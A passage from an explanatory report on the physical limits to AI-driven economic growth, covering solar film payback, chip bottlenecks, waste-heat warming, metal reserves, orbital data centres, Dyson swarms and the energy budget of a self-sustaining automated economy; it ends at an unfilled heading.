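The least certain part of the design is whether it can work with so little material. Building a conventional solar installation takes the equivalent of at least 940 MJ of electricity per square metre, while building the film with its cables and converter takes 6 MJ, less than a hundredth as much. Nobody has shown that a panel made with so little material can survive a year of wind, hail and dust.

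The perovskite cells are the least proven part of the film. Cells with two perovskite layers have reached 28% efficiency in the laboratory, so 25% is a reasonable target, but nobody makes them on a large scale. The batteries need a catalyst to help the iron react with air, and researchers have tested it for only hundreds of hours, far short of the 8,760 hours in a year. A simpler catalyst would lower the batteries' efficiency from 55% to about 50%.

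If the economy doubled every 16 days, only about 16% of its batteries would be more than six weeks old at any time. Even if batteries failed after six weeks, replacing them would slow growth only a little, because they account for only a fifth of the payback time. Short battery lives would matter much more once growth slowed.

Bad weather could be a bigger problem. Judging by the embodied energy figures, the batteries seem to hold about 12 hours' supply, enough for a night but not for several cloudy days. Smelters can't simply switch off, because the metal inside them would solidify. The economy would need more storage, or power lines to places with different weather, and either would lengthen the payback time.

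AI models also did much of the detailed work. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 helped design the power system, and Claude Opus 4.8 estimated the weight of each factory. Binder checked the ten most important factories against today's industries. Most were between one and six times lighter for the work they do, and two were heavier. The main exception was the trucks, which break even 19 times sooner than today's, mainly because they would run day and night. This check makes a large error in the total less likely, but it can't show whether the designs would work.

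### Would chips or robots hold back growth?

Even if film doubled every 16 days, the whole economy would grow more slowly unless other industries were redesigned too. With today's methods in those industries, even free energy would allow a growth rate of only about 1.5 per year, or a doubling every five and a half months. Binder expects mining and smelting to keep up, but thinks vehicles, robots and chips could be harder because their supply chains are long and their limits are hard to work out from basic physics.

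Chips look like the most serious problem. *The AI industrial explosion* puts the production time for an advanced chip at 90 days. If the economy doubled every 16 days, it would grow about 50-fold while a single batch was being made. Even if AI cut production time to 30 days, the economy would nearly quadruple during production. Chip factories would therefore have to be far larger than current demand required, which would tie up a lot of energy and equipment.

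Some readers argued that chips could be the main obstacle even to doubling once a year. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the equipment an automated economy needs, and that it could make up for long production times by building more chip factories. But Binder had not studied the chip industry in detail, and the input-output tables might hide a bottleneck inside a larger industry. The test with tenfold costs shows that expensive chips would not stop growth, but not how quickly anyone could copy the machines, made by a single Dutch company, that print the most advanced chips. Older kinds of chips would be easier to produce in large numbers, but less efficient.

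Robots should be a smaller problem, since they use much the same parts as cars. The Chinese company Unitree already sells a child-sized humanoid for about $13,500, according to Binder. The AI to run them is less certain. Binder's calculations assume AI that can already do any job a person can, using an amount of computing comparable to the human brain's. If it needed a thousand times as much, Binder concedes, growth could be much slower until the AI became more efficient.

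One reader of *The AI industrial explosion* thinks that robot factories could grow faster if they were smaller. Most industrial processes speed up in proportion to how much the machines shrink, so the reader estimates that a machine shop at a fifth of normal size could double in about five weeks. Miniature factories could multiply first and then build full-sized ones. But ovens and electric motors don't follow this rule, and a solar economy would need a lot of both.

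### Would people want or allow such growth?

Binder calculates how fast an economy could grow if its owners wanted it to, but does not forecast that it will. Vasco Grilo, who reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), a podcast interview with Binder, commented that the work shows an industrial explosion is possible but provides very little evidence of how likely it is.

The economist Samuel Hammond doubts that such growth would happen. His *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), published by the Foundation for American Innovation, responds to earlier forecasts that AI could make the world economy grow by 30% a year. One of his objections is that those forecasts depend on capital never running into diminishing returns, a condition that Lemoine's model shares. Another is that new ideas are getting harder to find. Research productivity in the United States halves about every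 13 years, according to a study he cites.

The second objection doesn't apply to Binder's calculations, which assume no new ideas beyond those needed to automate work or, for the solar film, a fixed design. The first objection applies only in part. A new factory identical to an existing one should produce just as much, given the same inputs, including workers. Today there may be no workers to staff it, but robots would remove that limit. Diminishing returns would then come mainly from poorer ores and a lack of land, which would matter more as the economy became very large.

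Hammond's point about demand is harder to dismiss. He argues that if the owners of machines spent all their income on more machines, production would outrun consumption, profits would collapse and the result would resemble China's empty "ghost cities". A reader of Binder's series raised the same objection by asking who would buy a car every other day.

Binder argues that people could use far more than they have now, since raising everyone to the living standards of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. Binder adds that an economy that spent half its output on consumption would still double every 20 months. These are good reasons to expect several doublings. But an economy that doubled every 16 days would pass ten times today's output in less than two months, and consumer demand could not justify that pace for long.

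Military strength depends heavily on industrial output, so a government that feared its rival might keep building factories long after its citizens had everything they wanted. In one example in *The AI industrial explosion*, two countries start out equal, and each could grow at a continuous rate of 0.8 a year by reinvesting everything. If one does so and the other reinvests half, the first has about twice the output of the second after two years.

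Binder uses the same argument against the idea that regulation would stop the growth. If one American state banned the robots, investors would build in another, and if the United States banned them, China could end up with a much larger industrial base. Even if the two countries agreed on a ban, they would have to keep robots and AI out of every other country. Binder probably underestimates governments. Very few companies can make advanced chips or the machines that print them, so the countries where those companies operate could delay an automated economy for years, until someone else learned to make the chips.

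## When would sunlight, materials or waste heat stop the growth?

The Earth could probably support an economy that used 25 to 50 times as much energy as the world does now. Beyond that, shortages of land and several metals, and the heat from using so much energy, would all become serious at about the same time. Reaching that point would take about five doublings, or two centuries at the 1.7% growth of 2025. An economy that doubled every year would get there in five years, and one that doubled every 16 days in less than three months.

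Today's AI is far below these limits. The world's data centres use an average of 0.055 terawatts, out of humanity's total of about 20 terawatts.

### Sunlight and land

About 174,000 terawatts of sunlight reach the Earth, according to *The Industrial Revolution Reconsidered* (Naudé, 2026). Clouds, ice and bright ground reflect 30% of it, and the Earth absorbs the other 121,500 terawatts, about 6,000 times as much power as people use.

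Solar panels could capture only a small part of this. According to IEA PVPS figures, a typical silicon installation delivers an average of 28 watts per square metre over its life. Supplying 20 terawatts would take about 700,000 square kilometres of panels, roughly the area of Texas, or 0.5% of the world's land. The solar farms would cover two or three times that area, because the rows need gaps to avoid shading each other.

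The thin solar film that Damon Binder designed for a fast-growing economy delivers 40 watts per square metre at a sunny site. Covering all the world's land with it would produce about 6,000 terawatts but leave nowhere to live or grow food. Covering a tenth of the land, an area about one and a half times the size of the Sahara, would produce 600 terawatts. That figure is a little high, since most land gets less sunshine than a desert.

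### How waste heat warms the planet

Nearly all the energy that people use ends up as heat, and the Earth can lose heat only by radiating it to space. In 1969, the Soviet climatologist Mikhail Budyko warned that if energy use kept growing at the same rate, this heat would be comparable to the heat Earth receives from the Sun within two hundred years (Balbi and Lingam, 2024, *Waste Heat and Habitability*).

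The Earth's surface is 510 trillion square metres, so 510 terawatts of heat is one watt per square metre. Today's energy use of 20 terawatts adds 0.04 watts per square metre, while the greenhouse gases that people have added to the air trap about 2.7, nearly 70 times as much. But energy use would reach 510 terawatts, 25 times today's level, in fewer than five doublings, and would then add more than a third as much heat as those greenhouse gases do now.

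To estimate the warming, start with the 121,500 terawatts that the Earth absorbs from the Sun, which is 238 watts per square metre. At a steady temperature, the Earth radiates as much as it receives. The radiation is proportional to the fourth power of the temperature *T*, measured from absolute zero. If people add *Q* watts per square metre, the temperature must rise until the Earth radiates 238 + *Q*, so

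$$\frac{\Delta T}{T} = \left(1 + \frac{Q}{238}\right)^{1/4} - 1$$

The average surface temperature is about 288 kelvin (15 °C), so one extra watt per square metre warms the Earth by 0.3 °C.

That is an underestimate, because warmer air holds more water vapour, which is a greenhouse gas, and melting ice exposes darker ground. Climate scientists' central estimate is that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air adds about 3.9 watts per square metre and eventually causes about 3 °C of warming. At that ratio, 510 terawatts would warm the Earth by about 0.8 °C. Balbi and Lingam also compared their formula with climate simulations for the United States and western Europe. For 1.2 watts per square metre, the formula gives 0.36 °C, while the simulations gave 0.44 to 0.54 °C.

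The table uses the simple formula and assumes that none of the energy comes from sunlight.

| Heat released (terawatts) | Watts per square metre | Warming | Doublings from today | Years at 1.7% growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 (today) | 0.04 | 0.01 °C | 0 | 0 |
| 510 | 1 | 0.3 °C | 4.7 | 190 |
| 1,380 | 2.7 | 0.8 °C | 6.1 | 250 |
| 10,400 | 20 | 6 °C | 9.0 | 370 |
| 88,000 | 172 | 42 °C | 12.1 | 490 |
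| 220,000 | 432 | 85 °C | 13.4 | 550 |

Balbi and Lingam chose warming of 6 °C and 42 °C as thresholds for habitability. One set of ecological models suggests that a rapid rise of 6 °C could cause a global collapse of biodiversity. With a rise of 42 °C, so much water vapour would reach the upper atmosphere that the Earth could begin losing its oceans to space. With a rise of 85 °C, the oceans would boil. About 4,000 terawatts of waste heat would be enough to warm the Earth by 6 °C if water vapour and melting ice amplified the warming as they amplify warming from carbon dioxide.

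Waste heat would also warm some places much more than others. If people used all 510 terawatts on 1% of the Earth's surface, an area a little over half the size of the Sahara, the heat there would average 100 watts per square metre, half as much as the sunlight a desert receives.

Waste heat is in one way easier to deal with than carbon dioxide, because it soon stops warming the Earth if people stop producing it, while carbon dioxide keeps trapping heat for centuries after the fuel has burned. People could also offset waste heat by reducing the sunlight that the Earth absorbs. Balbi and Lingam mention spraying reflective particles into the air, building sunshades in space and, more ambitiously, moving the planet further from the Sun. Offsetting one watt per square metre would take a cut of about 0.4% in absorbed sunlight. Offsetting 20 would take more than 8%, which would leave noticeably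 less light for crops and solar panels.

### Why solar panels add less heat than reactors

Coal, uranium and the hydrogen used in fusion hold energy that would otherwise stay stored, so using them adds new heat. A nuclear plant turns about a third of its heat into electricity, so each joule of electricity adds about three joules of heat, including the joule released when the electricity is used. At that ratio, 170 terawatts of nuclear electricity would release 510 terawatts of heat.

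Most of the sunlight that a solar panel collects would have warmed the ground anyway, so the panel adds heat only by absorbing sunlight that the ground would have reflected. Balbi and Lingam calculate that perfectly black panels with perfect efficiency would add 0.3 joules of heat per joule of electricity on a planet that reflects 30% of its sunlight.

Real panels are less efficient, so they must cover more ground and can darken more of it. Suppose a desert site receives an average of 200 watts per square metre and its sand reflects 35%, or 70 watts. A film that reflects only 10%, or 20 watts, makes the site absorb 50 watts more. The film delivers 40 watts of electricity, so each joule of electricity adds 1.25 joules of heat. On grassland that reflects 20%, the figure falls to 0.5. Both figures are slightly too high, because clouds and air would have absorbed some of the reflected light before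 it escaped to space. Panels floating on the sea would add almost no heat, since water already absorbs more than 90% of sunlight, but they would have to survive storms.

Solar electricity could therefore reach about 400 terawatts in bright deserts, or 1,000 on grassland, before it added one watt per square metre of heat. The warming from solar panels also has an upper limit, unlike the warming from fuel. If perfectly black panels covered the whole Earth, the planet would absorb the 30% of sunlight that it now reflects. By the simple formula, it would warm by about 27 °C, which would be catastrophic but would not boil the oceans.

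The researcher Carl Shulman considers waste heat the hardest of the Earth's physical limits to engineer around. He estimates that machines could harvest 5 to 10% of the sunlight that reaches the Earth, enough for about a million watts per person. If computers became as efficient as the human brain, which uses 20 watts, that would power the equivalent of 50,000 brains for each person alive.

Shulman is probably right about heat if the energy comes from fission or fusion, but with solar power, land may run out first. Even 5% of the sunlight is 8,700 terawatts, more than Binder's film could deliver if it covered all the world's land. Meeting Shulman's budget with solar power would require much more efficient panels or a large part of the oceans.

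### Forecasts of boiling oceans

The best-known calculation of this kind is by the physicist Tom Murphy of the University of California San Diego. If energy use keeps growing by 2.3% a year, or tenfold a century, and the energy does not come from sunlight, Murphy calculates that the Earth's surface would reach the boiling point of water in a little over 400 years. Murphy told UC San Diego that the calculation was meant to show that growth has to stop at some point, and that it was not a prediction because people would obviously stop growth before the oceans boiled.

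Naudé applies Murphy's method to an economy with artificial superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. Naudé calculates that if output grows by 35% a year and energy use grows 90% as fast, or 31.5% a year, the oceans boil after about 26 years. The correct answer is 30 years, because the growth rate of energy use is 0.315 and Naudé divides by 0.35. Naudé also says the oceans would boil even if all the energy were renewable, which is wrong for solar panels on Earth.

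Nachtrieb and Smith call the boiling point the "Kelvin Limit" and calculate that Earth would reach it in 67 years if energy use grew by 15% a year. Their model leaves out the greenhouse effect, so it starts Earth at −18 °C. Starting from the real 15 °C shortens the time to 62 years. The 15% rate comes from data centres, and applying it to all the world's energy use affects the result much more than the starting temperature does. If only data centres' energy use grew that fast, they would take about a century to boil the oceans by themselves.

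According to a blog post about the paper, *The Kelvin Limit* (2026), even 67 years is too long an estimate, because the Earth would become uninhabitable well before the oceans boiled. At 15% growth, the 6 °C threshold is about 42 years away.

These dates depend mostly on the growth rate and hardly at all on the starting point or the exact threshold. Boiling the oceans takes 21 times as much energy as warming the planet by 6 °C, but that is fewer than five doublings. Balbi and Lingam find that a planet whose energy use grows by about 1% a year becomes uninhabitable within 1,000 years of the start of that growth. They see three possible outcomes: the civilisation destroys itself, stops increasing its energy use, or moves some of that use into space.

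More fuel would not help. Nachtrieb and Smith estimate that deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen that fusion reactors could burn, holds 15.8 trillion exajoules in the oceans. At 510 terawatts, that would last about a billion years. In their simulation, fusion and solar power keep up with 15% growth in AI's demand until the deuterium runs out in 2200, but their Kelvin Limit implies that the oceans would have boiled about a century earlier.

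### A countdown of six and a half years

*The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration, Part II* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026) forecasts ecological collapse when the Earth reaches 1.5 °C above pre-industrial temperatures, in about 6.5 years. The Earth now absorbs more heat than it radiates, by about 1.36 watts per square metre, or 2.19 × 10²² joules a year. Zhu and Zhu estimate that another 1.42 × 10²³ joules would cause the remaining 0.3 °C of warming, and at the current rate the Earth would accumulate that much heat in 6.5 years. They think uncontrolled growth in AI could shorten this to four or five years.

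The arithmetic is correct, but the heat has very little to do with AI. Zhu and Zhu call the imbalance "waste heat", although they acknowledge that carbon emissions are its main cause. The world's annual energy use, about 6.3 × 10²⁰ joules, equals 3% of the imbalance, and the 485 TWh used by data centres in 2025 equals 0.008%.

To shorten the countdown from 6.5 years to five, AI would have to release an average of about 200 terawatts of heat, ten times as much power as the world uses now. Shortening it to four years would take more than 400 terawatts. The world is expected to add about 12 terawatts of generating capacity in the next decade. AI could make global warming worse over this period if its electricity came from gas and coal, but the carbon dioxide would do far more damage than the heat.

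In the countdown, the Earth also warms by almost half a degree per decade, about twice as fast as it has been warming. 1.5 °C is a target that governments agreed on, not a known point of collapse, though the risks rise with every fraction of a degree.

Their first paper, *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* (2026), makes a more reasonable argument and gives no dates. It proposes comparing the heat AI produces with the heat it prevents elsewhere. For example, calculating better routes for the world's 40,000 large cargo ships might use tens of thousands of kilowatt-hours and save tens of thousands of tonnes of fuel. The authors worry that an automated economy would use such savings for further growth. *Autocatalytic knowledge dynamics in the AI era* (2026) likewise describes carbon-free energy as only a temporary remedy, because a growing AI industry would keep heating the air.

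### Which materials would run short

Binder also estimates how much of each element the thin solar film, its power lines and its batteries would need. The table compares some of these amounts with the world's reserves, which are deposits that companies could mine profitably now, and with its resources, which include deposits that might become worth mining later. All amounts are in millions of tonnes.

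| Element | For 100 TW | For 1,000 TW | For all land (6,000 TW) | Reserves | Resources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caesium | 0.31 | 3.1 | 18 | at most 0.19 | no figure |
| Iodine | 9.1 | 91 | 541 | 6.3 | at least 90,000 |
| Tin | 1.2 | 12 | 74 | 6.0 | no figure |
| Nickel | 26 | 259 | 1,546 | 140 | at least 350 |
| Copper | 88 | 884 | 5,269 | 980 | 1,500 |
| Lead | 6.1 | 61 | 361 | 95 | at least 2,000 |
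| Iron | 2,751 | 27,512 | 163,971 | 87,000 | at least 260,000 |

Caesium and iodine, which both go into the film's perovskite layers, would run short first, at 60 to 70 terawatts, less than two doublings from today. Seawater contains plenty of iodine, though extracting it would cost more. Caesium is harder to find, but Binder thinks perovskites without it should be possible. Silicon panels need neither element, so the worst outcome would be a return to those panels, which take longer to generate as much energy as was used to make them.

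Demand for tin and nickel would exceed reserves at around 500 terawatts. Most of the nickel goes into the batteries, so an economy could use less of it by choosing another kind of battery or by running its factories only in daylight.

The table suggests that the system would use up all known copper resources at about 1,700 terawatts, when panels covered less than 30% of the land. Binder expects copper to become a limit later, only once panels cover most of the land. Aluminium could replace much of the copper. It is far more abundant, and power companies already use it for long-distance lines, although an aluminium cable has to be thicker to carry the same current.

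Reserves are a poor guide to what is in the ground, because they grow when prices rise and companies look for more. But the table covers only the power system, and the robots, factories and computers would need metals too. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates 20 billion tons of copper, nearly four times Binder's figure for all land.

Recycling would also have to lose very little material. The film and its grid last only a year, so an economy running on 1,000 terawatts would have to recycle 884 million tonnes of copper every year. If it lost 5% of that, it would have to mine 44 million tonnes a year to replace it, about twice what the world's mines produce now.

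### Data centres in orbit

Moving computers into space would avoid the limits on land and heat. The computers would radiate their heat directly into space, and only their results would come down to Earth. Collecting sunlight in orbit and beaming the power down would still heat the Earth, because it would bring in energy that would otherwise have missed the planet.

In a suitable orbit, a solar panel is almost never in shadow and receives about 1,360 watts per square metre, nearly seven times the average at a sunny site on the ground. At 25% efficiency, a one-gigawatt data centre in orbit would need about three square kilometres of panels.

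Data centres in orbit are hard to cool, even though space is cold, because there is no air or water to carry heat away. Zhu and Zhu think radiating heat is so inefficient, and launches use so much energy, that orbital data centres cannot do much to relieve the Earth. But a flat radiator at 60 °C gives off about 630 watts per square metre from each side. Radiating a gigawatt would take about 0.8 square kilometres of radiator, or somewhat more because the radiator also absorbs some heat from the Earth. That is very large, but less than a third of the area of the solar panels.

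Putting a kilogram into low orbit takes at least 33 MJ, mostly to reach a speed of nearly eight kilometres a second. A rocket the size of SpaceX's Starship burns roughly 1,000 tonnes of methane, which releases about 50 terajoules. If it carries 100 tonnes, the launch uses about 500 MJ per kilogram of payload. Nobody has built a computing satellite on this scale, but if we assume that a complete one, with its chips, panels and radiators, produces 50 watts per kilogram, it would take about four months to produce as much energy as its launch used.

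Zhu and Zhu propose a similar test for heat, in which an orbital data centre has to spare the Earth at least as much heat as its launch released. With the same numbers, it would pass after four months. If it lasted five years, it would spare the Earth about 15 times the heat of its launch.

However, the satellite's electricity stays in orbit, so the energy to make fuel for new launches has to come from the ground for as long as the fleet keeps growing. Adding one terawatt of orbital computing a year would mean launching 20 million tonnes. The fuel would hold about 10 exajoules, or 1.6% of the world's annual energy use, which is manageable. The number of flights would be a bigger obstacle, at 200,000 a year, or one every two and a half minutes.

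Cost is the main obstacle to computing in orbit for now. At 8 cents per kWh, five years of electricity for one kilowatt of computing costs about $3,500. The equipment to run that kilowatt in orbit would weigh 20 kilograms, so the electricity savings would cover the launch only at $175 per kilogram or less. Launches have recently cost thousands of dollars per kilogram. Companies that would otherwise wait years for a grid connection might pay more than $175, but their chips would be hard to repair.

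Early in 2026 SpaceX asked American regulators for approval to launch a constellation of AI data centres, according to Nachtrieb and Smith. (Smith works for Blue Origin, a rival rocket company that also stands to gain from moving industry into space.) SpaceX gave the transition to a Kardashev Type II civilisation as a main reason. The Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev used that term in 1964 for a civilisation that controls its star's entire energy output. The sites that led Epoch AI's rankings in November 2026, New Carlisle and SpaceX's Colossus 2, are both on the ground.

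### Dismantling Mercury

The Sun gives off about two billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth. An economy that used the Sun's entire output would have doubled 44 times from today. In 1960 the physicist Freeman Dyson proposed that an advanced civilisation might surround its star with solar collectors. People now call this a Dyson sphere, or a Dyson swarm if the collectors orbit separately.

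Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg calculated in *Eternity in Six Hours* (2013) how quickly machines could take Mercury apart to build a swarm of solar collectors. They assumed that the machines start with one square kilometre of collectors, which turn a third of the sunlight into usable energy. A tenth of that energy lifts material off the planet, and half the material is suitable for making more collectors. Making the collectors and moving them into position takes five years. On these assumptions, the machines would use up Mercury in 31 years.

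In this plan, each collector needs less than three days to supply the energy to lift the material for another. Sunlight at Mercury's distance averages about 9,100 watts per square metre, lifting a kilogram off the planet takes about 9 MJ, and a collector weighs about 4 kilograms per square metre. But a new collector starts operating only after five years. In that time the existing swarm can lift enough material to make itself nearly 700 times larger, and six such rounds are enough to use up the planet.

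Construction time therefore matters far more than energy. If construction took one year instead of five, the same calculation would give about eight years for the whole planet. If the machines could not do the work without human help, the plan would fail however much energy they had. Nobody has yet mined anything on another planet or built a factory there that could copy itself.

A finished swarm would need a gap to let sunlight reach the Earth, but this would reduce the energy it collects by less than a billionth.

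After that, growth would depend on reaching other stars, and the speed of light would limit it. Nachtrieb and Smith imagine a civilisation that fills a sphere of radius *X* and uses all the starlight inside it. Its energy supply is proportional to *X*³, so it grows at a rate of three times the speed of the frontier divided by *X*. The frontier cannot move faster than light, *c*, so

$$g \le \frac{3c}{X}$$

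Growth of 15% a year would have to slow once the sphere's radius reached 20 light years, and growth of 1% a year would have to slow at 300 light years. The civilisation could keep expanding, but its energy supply would grow only with the cube of time, so each doubling would take longer than the one before.

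## When does an AI need a power source that pays back its own expansion?

An AI needs such a power source only if nobody else supplies it with energy and equipment. Today's AI companies buy both from the human economy, so they need money instead. An automated economy that had to build its own power plants, chips and robots would need one, because all the energy for its growth would have to come from power plants it already had.

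### AI that buys its power

OpenAI has published enough figures to compare its revenue with its electricity use. *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (Friar, 2026), by chief financial officer Sarah Friar, gives the company's computing capacity and annualised revenue for three years. The last column of the table assumes that the hardware ran at full power all year.

| Year | Capacity | Annualised revenue | Revenue per kWh |
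|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 gigawatts | $2 billion | $1.14 |
| 2024 | 0.6 gigawatts | $6 billion | $1.14 |
| 2025 | 1.9 gigawatts | $20 billion | $1.20 |

At 8 cents per kWh, electricity would cost about 7% of this revenue. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* treats the gigawatts as the peak draw of the computing equipment alone. Adding 20% for cooling and the rest of the building lowers the 2025 figure to $1.00 per kWh, while running the equipment below full power raises it.

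The computers cost far more than the electricity. At the IEA's prices, a cutting-edge data centre written off over five years costs $0.91 to $1.14 for every kilowatt-hour it could use. Electricity brings the total to roughly $1.00 to $1.20, which would use up about all of OpenAI's revenue before it paid any staff. The company planned to spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, three times as much as in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, reports that OpenAI told investors it expected to burn $278 billion in cash.

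Friar argues that revenue pays for computing, which brings in more revenue. For now, investors cover part of the cost, so OpenAI can expand before its income catches up.

The energy system that supplies AI companies still has to produce a surplus. If the world's mines, wells and power plants used more energy than they delivered, data centres could not run for long at any price. They deliver far more than they use, and AI is small enough for them to support its growth. AI-focused data centres used about 155 TWh in 2025. Suppose their use grew by another 50% in a year and solar panels supplied the increase. Making the panels would take between about 78 and 290 TWh, depending on whether a panel needs one year or 3.7 years to generate the energy used to make it. The higher figure is nearly twice what these data centres used in 2025, so AI's own electricity supply could not have covered it, but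 it is only 1% of the world's electricity.

AI would gradually lose this advantage. If it kept growing by 50% a year, it would use a tenth of today's world electricity supply in about seven years. Making panels for the next year's growth would then take between 5% and 19% of that supply. As AI's share of the economy grew, the rest of the economy could help it grow less.

Owning a power plant doesn't make an AI company self-sufficient. xAI still relied on other companies to make the gas turbines at its Memphis site and to supply the gas.

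### AI that only maintains itself

An AI that had no outside suppliers but didn't need to grow would have a much easier requirement to meet. Its power source would only have to supply enough energy to run the computers and replace equipment as it wore out.

Suppose computing takes half the electricity, and computers last five years. If making a computer takes as much energy as it uses in six months, replacing old computers takes 5% of the electricity, which leaves 45% for replacing power equipment. The minimum EROI is then 2.2. If making a computer takes as much energy as it uses in two years, the minimum is 3.3. If robots, factories and repairs took another fifth of the electricity, the minimum would rise to 4 in the first example and 10 in the second. Solar panels have a lifetime EROI of 20 to 30, so they would probably exceed these minimums even with some storage.

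Such an AI could still become more capable. Ajeya Cotra suggests in Planned Obsolescence that a self-sufficient AI population might at first grow by distilling itself into smaller models, trained to imitate a larger one, so that more copies could run on the same hardware. She expects these software gains to run out eventually, after which the population would need more chips and power.

### AI that lives on a stock of fuel

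An economy that runs on fuel can expand quickly, because gas and coal plants have very short payback times. Mining and drilling must still return more energy than they use, and the fuel eventually runs out. If a stock would last *N* years at today's rate of use, and use grows at a continuous rate *g*, the stock lasts

$$t = \frac{\ln(1 + gN)}{g}$$

An energy stock that would last a thousand years at a constant rate of use would last 170 years if use grew 1.7% a year, 33 years if it grew 15% a year, and less than ten years if it doubled every year. Finding a second stock of the same size would add less than five years at 15% growth and one year if use doubled every year.

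If AI runs on fossil fuels, the atmosphere could limit its growth sooner. The IEA projects that generating electricity for data centres will emit about 350 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2035. That would be less than 1.5% of energy-sector emissions, as the IEA noted in its earlier forecast. But if data-centre emissions doubled six more times, they would be about as large as those of the entire energy sector.

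An automated economy could still start by burning fuel to build solar panels, as the solar industry has done. It would have to finish before the fuel ran out or the climate damage became too great.

### What a self-sustaining AI economy has to power

A growing, self-sustaining AI economy has to power all its activities, including its own expansion, at the same time. The table shows how it might divide its electricity while growing at a continuous rate of 20% a year, which would double its size in three and a half years. It assumes that panels and storage last 25 years and take 18 months to return the energy used to make them, and that computers last five years and take as much energy to make as they use in one year. It also assumes that computing uses 40% of the electricity.

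| Use | Share of electricity |
|---|---|
| Running the computers | 40% |
| Making additional panels and storage | 30% |
| Replacing old panels and storage | 6% |
| Making additional computers | 8% |
| Replacing old computers | 8% |
| Everything else | 8% |

At 25% growth, the same uses would take nearly 110% of the electricity, so the economy could not grow that fast. If it also supplied people with a fifth of its electricity, growth would fall to about 9.5% a year.

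"Everything else" includes a lot, and 8% is only a guess. The economy would have to build and charge robots, run mines and smelters, transport materials, repair power lines and recycle worn-out equipment. In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra describes robots digging up high-purity quartz, making it into silicon wafers, etching chips and putting up buildings to house them. Over many doublings, the AI would also have to find substitutes for scarce materials and cope with its own heat and pollution. It might need to protect itself from geomagnetic storms, which can damage power grids.

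Lemoine's condition for growth covers only the panels and the robots. An economy could meet it and still lack the electricity to run and replace its computers.

### Would this be a perpetual motion machine?

An economy can use energy to get more energy without violating the conservation of energy, because the extra energy comes from sunlight or fuel. Similarly, a forest can spread from a few seeds because its trees use sunlight to grow more leaves.

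The economist Carsten Herrmann-Pillath argues in *On the thermodynamic limits to AI-powered economic growth* that the thermodynamics of computing rules out explosive economic growth. He points out that producing knowledge takes equipment and energy, and uses the phrase "AI perpetual motion machine" for the belief that AI's discoveries will free AI from its energy constraints.

Herrmann-Pillath bases part of this argument on the Landauer limit and also draws on stochastic thermodynamics, which studies systems out of equilibrium. In his account, the heat a computer produces depends on how it is built, so real computers can't reach the Landauer limit even in theory. He suspects that large language models are especially wasteful because they process and store so much data.

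AI will probably never get close to the Landauer limit, but chips could become much more efficient while staying far above it. A minimum energy per operation would stop growth only if the energy supply also stopped growing, and the Landauer limit does not restrict the energy supply.

Herrmann-Pillath also doubts that AI could find the most efficient design for itself, because he thinks the problem is probably non-computable, meaning that no program can solve it in every case. He adds that an AI testing other AIs would have to be more complex than all of them and also test itself, which leads to logical paradoxes.

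Even if he is right about the best design, AI needs only a better one. No program can always find the shortest possible version of a file, but compression software still makes most files smaller. Engineers also keep making AI chips more efficient without knowing the best possible design. They can compare two designs with a power meter, which is much simpler than either chip.

His other two arguments are about the scale of growth. One is the rebound effect, which could bring an economy to its physical limits sooner but doesn't prevent growth before then. The other is that faster growth means more products, which people replace more often, so the economy uses more materials and damages the environment more.

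Herrmann-Pillath's strongest argument is about materials. Land, metals and waste heat would eventually stop growth on Earth, but probably only after about five doublings, which most people would call explosive if they happened within a decade. Environmental damage could justify stopping much earlier. A reader of his essay points out that this damage includes mining waste, groundwater depletion and species loss as well as heat. A follow-up on the same blog, *Towards a Pragmatist Thermodynamics of Technosphere Evolution* (2025), proposes designing technology for sustainability instead of efficiency. Environmental damage is a reason for people to limit growth, but it doesn't show that thermodynamics would limit it.

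### Can intelligence replace energy?

Intelligence can't create energy, but it can find better ways to capture and use it. How much this helps depends on what the energy is for. Computing could still become far more efficient, but an aluminium smelter already uses less than twice the thermodynamic minimum.

Computers use 56% of the electricity in the economy with 20% growth, including the electricity needed to make and replace them. If better software let the economy do the same work with a tenth of the computers, and 8% of the electricity was still enough for everything else, growth would rise to about 53% a year. Eliminating the remaining computers would raise growth only to 57%. Faster growth than that would require power equipment that took less energy to make or produced more electricity.

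AI could also help develop such a power source, as it helped with Damon Binder's thin-film solar design. If that design worked, it would speed up growth far more than any saving on computers, but it would still need sunlight.

### Do AI's energy savings already repay what it uses?

AI can also save energy in the human economy. The IEA (2026) estimates that existing uses of AI could save 13.5 exajoules a year by 2035 if companies adopted them widely. It expects data centres to use about 3.4 exajoules in 2030. The first figure is a potential saving and the second is a forecast of consumption in an earlier year, so their ratio doesn't show that AI will save four times as much energy as it uses.

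Data centres are forecast to use 3.4 exajoules, while AI could save 13.5 exajoules if companies overcame the barriers to using it. Most successes so far have been individual projects. Energy companies told the IEA that a lack of digital skills was the biggest obstacle, and much of the data AI would need is incomplete or kept in separate systems.

The savings also come largely from different kinds of AI than the frontier models behind most of the growth in data centres. Factories and power grids often use small, specialised models, which typically need many orders of magnitude less energy. A steelworks can use one to predict the temperature in a blast furnace and burn less fuel, and could keep doing so even if nobody trained another large chatbot. However, the 3.4 exajoules includes data centres that have nothing to do with AI, so it overstates AI's own use.

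The type of energy also matters, because data centres use electricity, while many of the savings are in fuel for vehicles and industrial heat. If power plants turned 30% of their fuel's energy into electricity, generating 3.4 exajoules would take about 11 exajoules of fuel, close to the total potential saving. With solar or wind power, the difference would be much smaller.

Rebound effects would also erase some of the savings. The IEA gives the example of people switching from public transport to self-driving cars. Faster economic growth from AI could erase all of the savings.

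Even if AI saved more energy than it used, it would not be self-sustaining. A steelworks that saves gas spends less on fuel and may pay an AI company for the software, but the AI company still has to buy electricity. The savings also cannot exceed the energy the economy would otherwise use. The 13.5 exajoules is about 3% of the energy that consumers and businesses use today. A growing AI economy would eventually need more energy than it could save, so it would have to build new supply.

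### What people still supply

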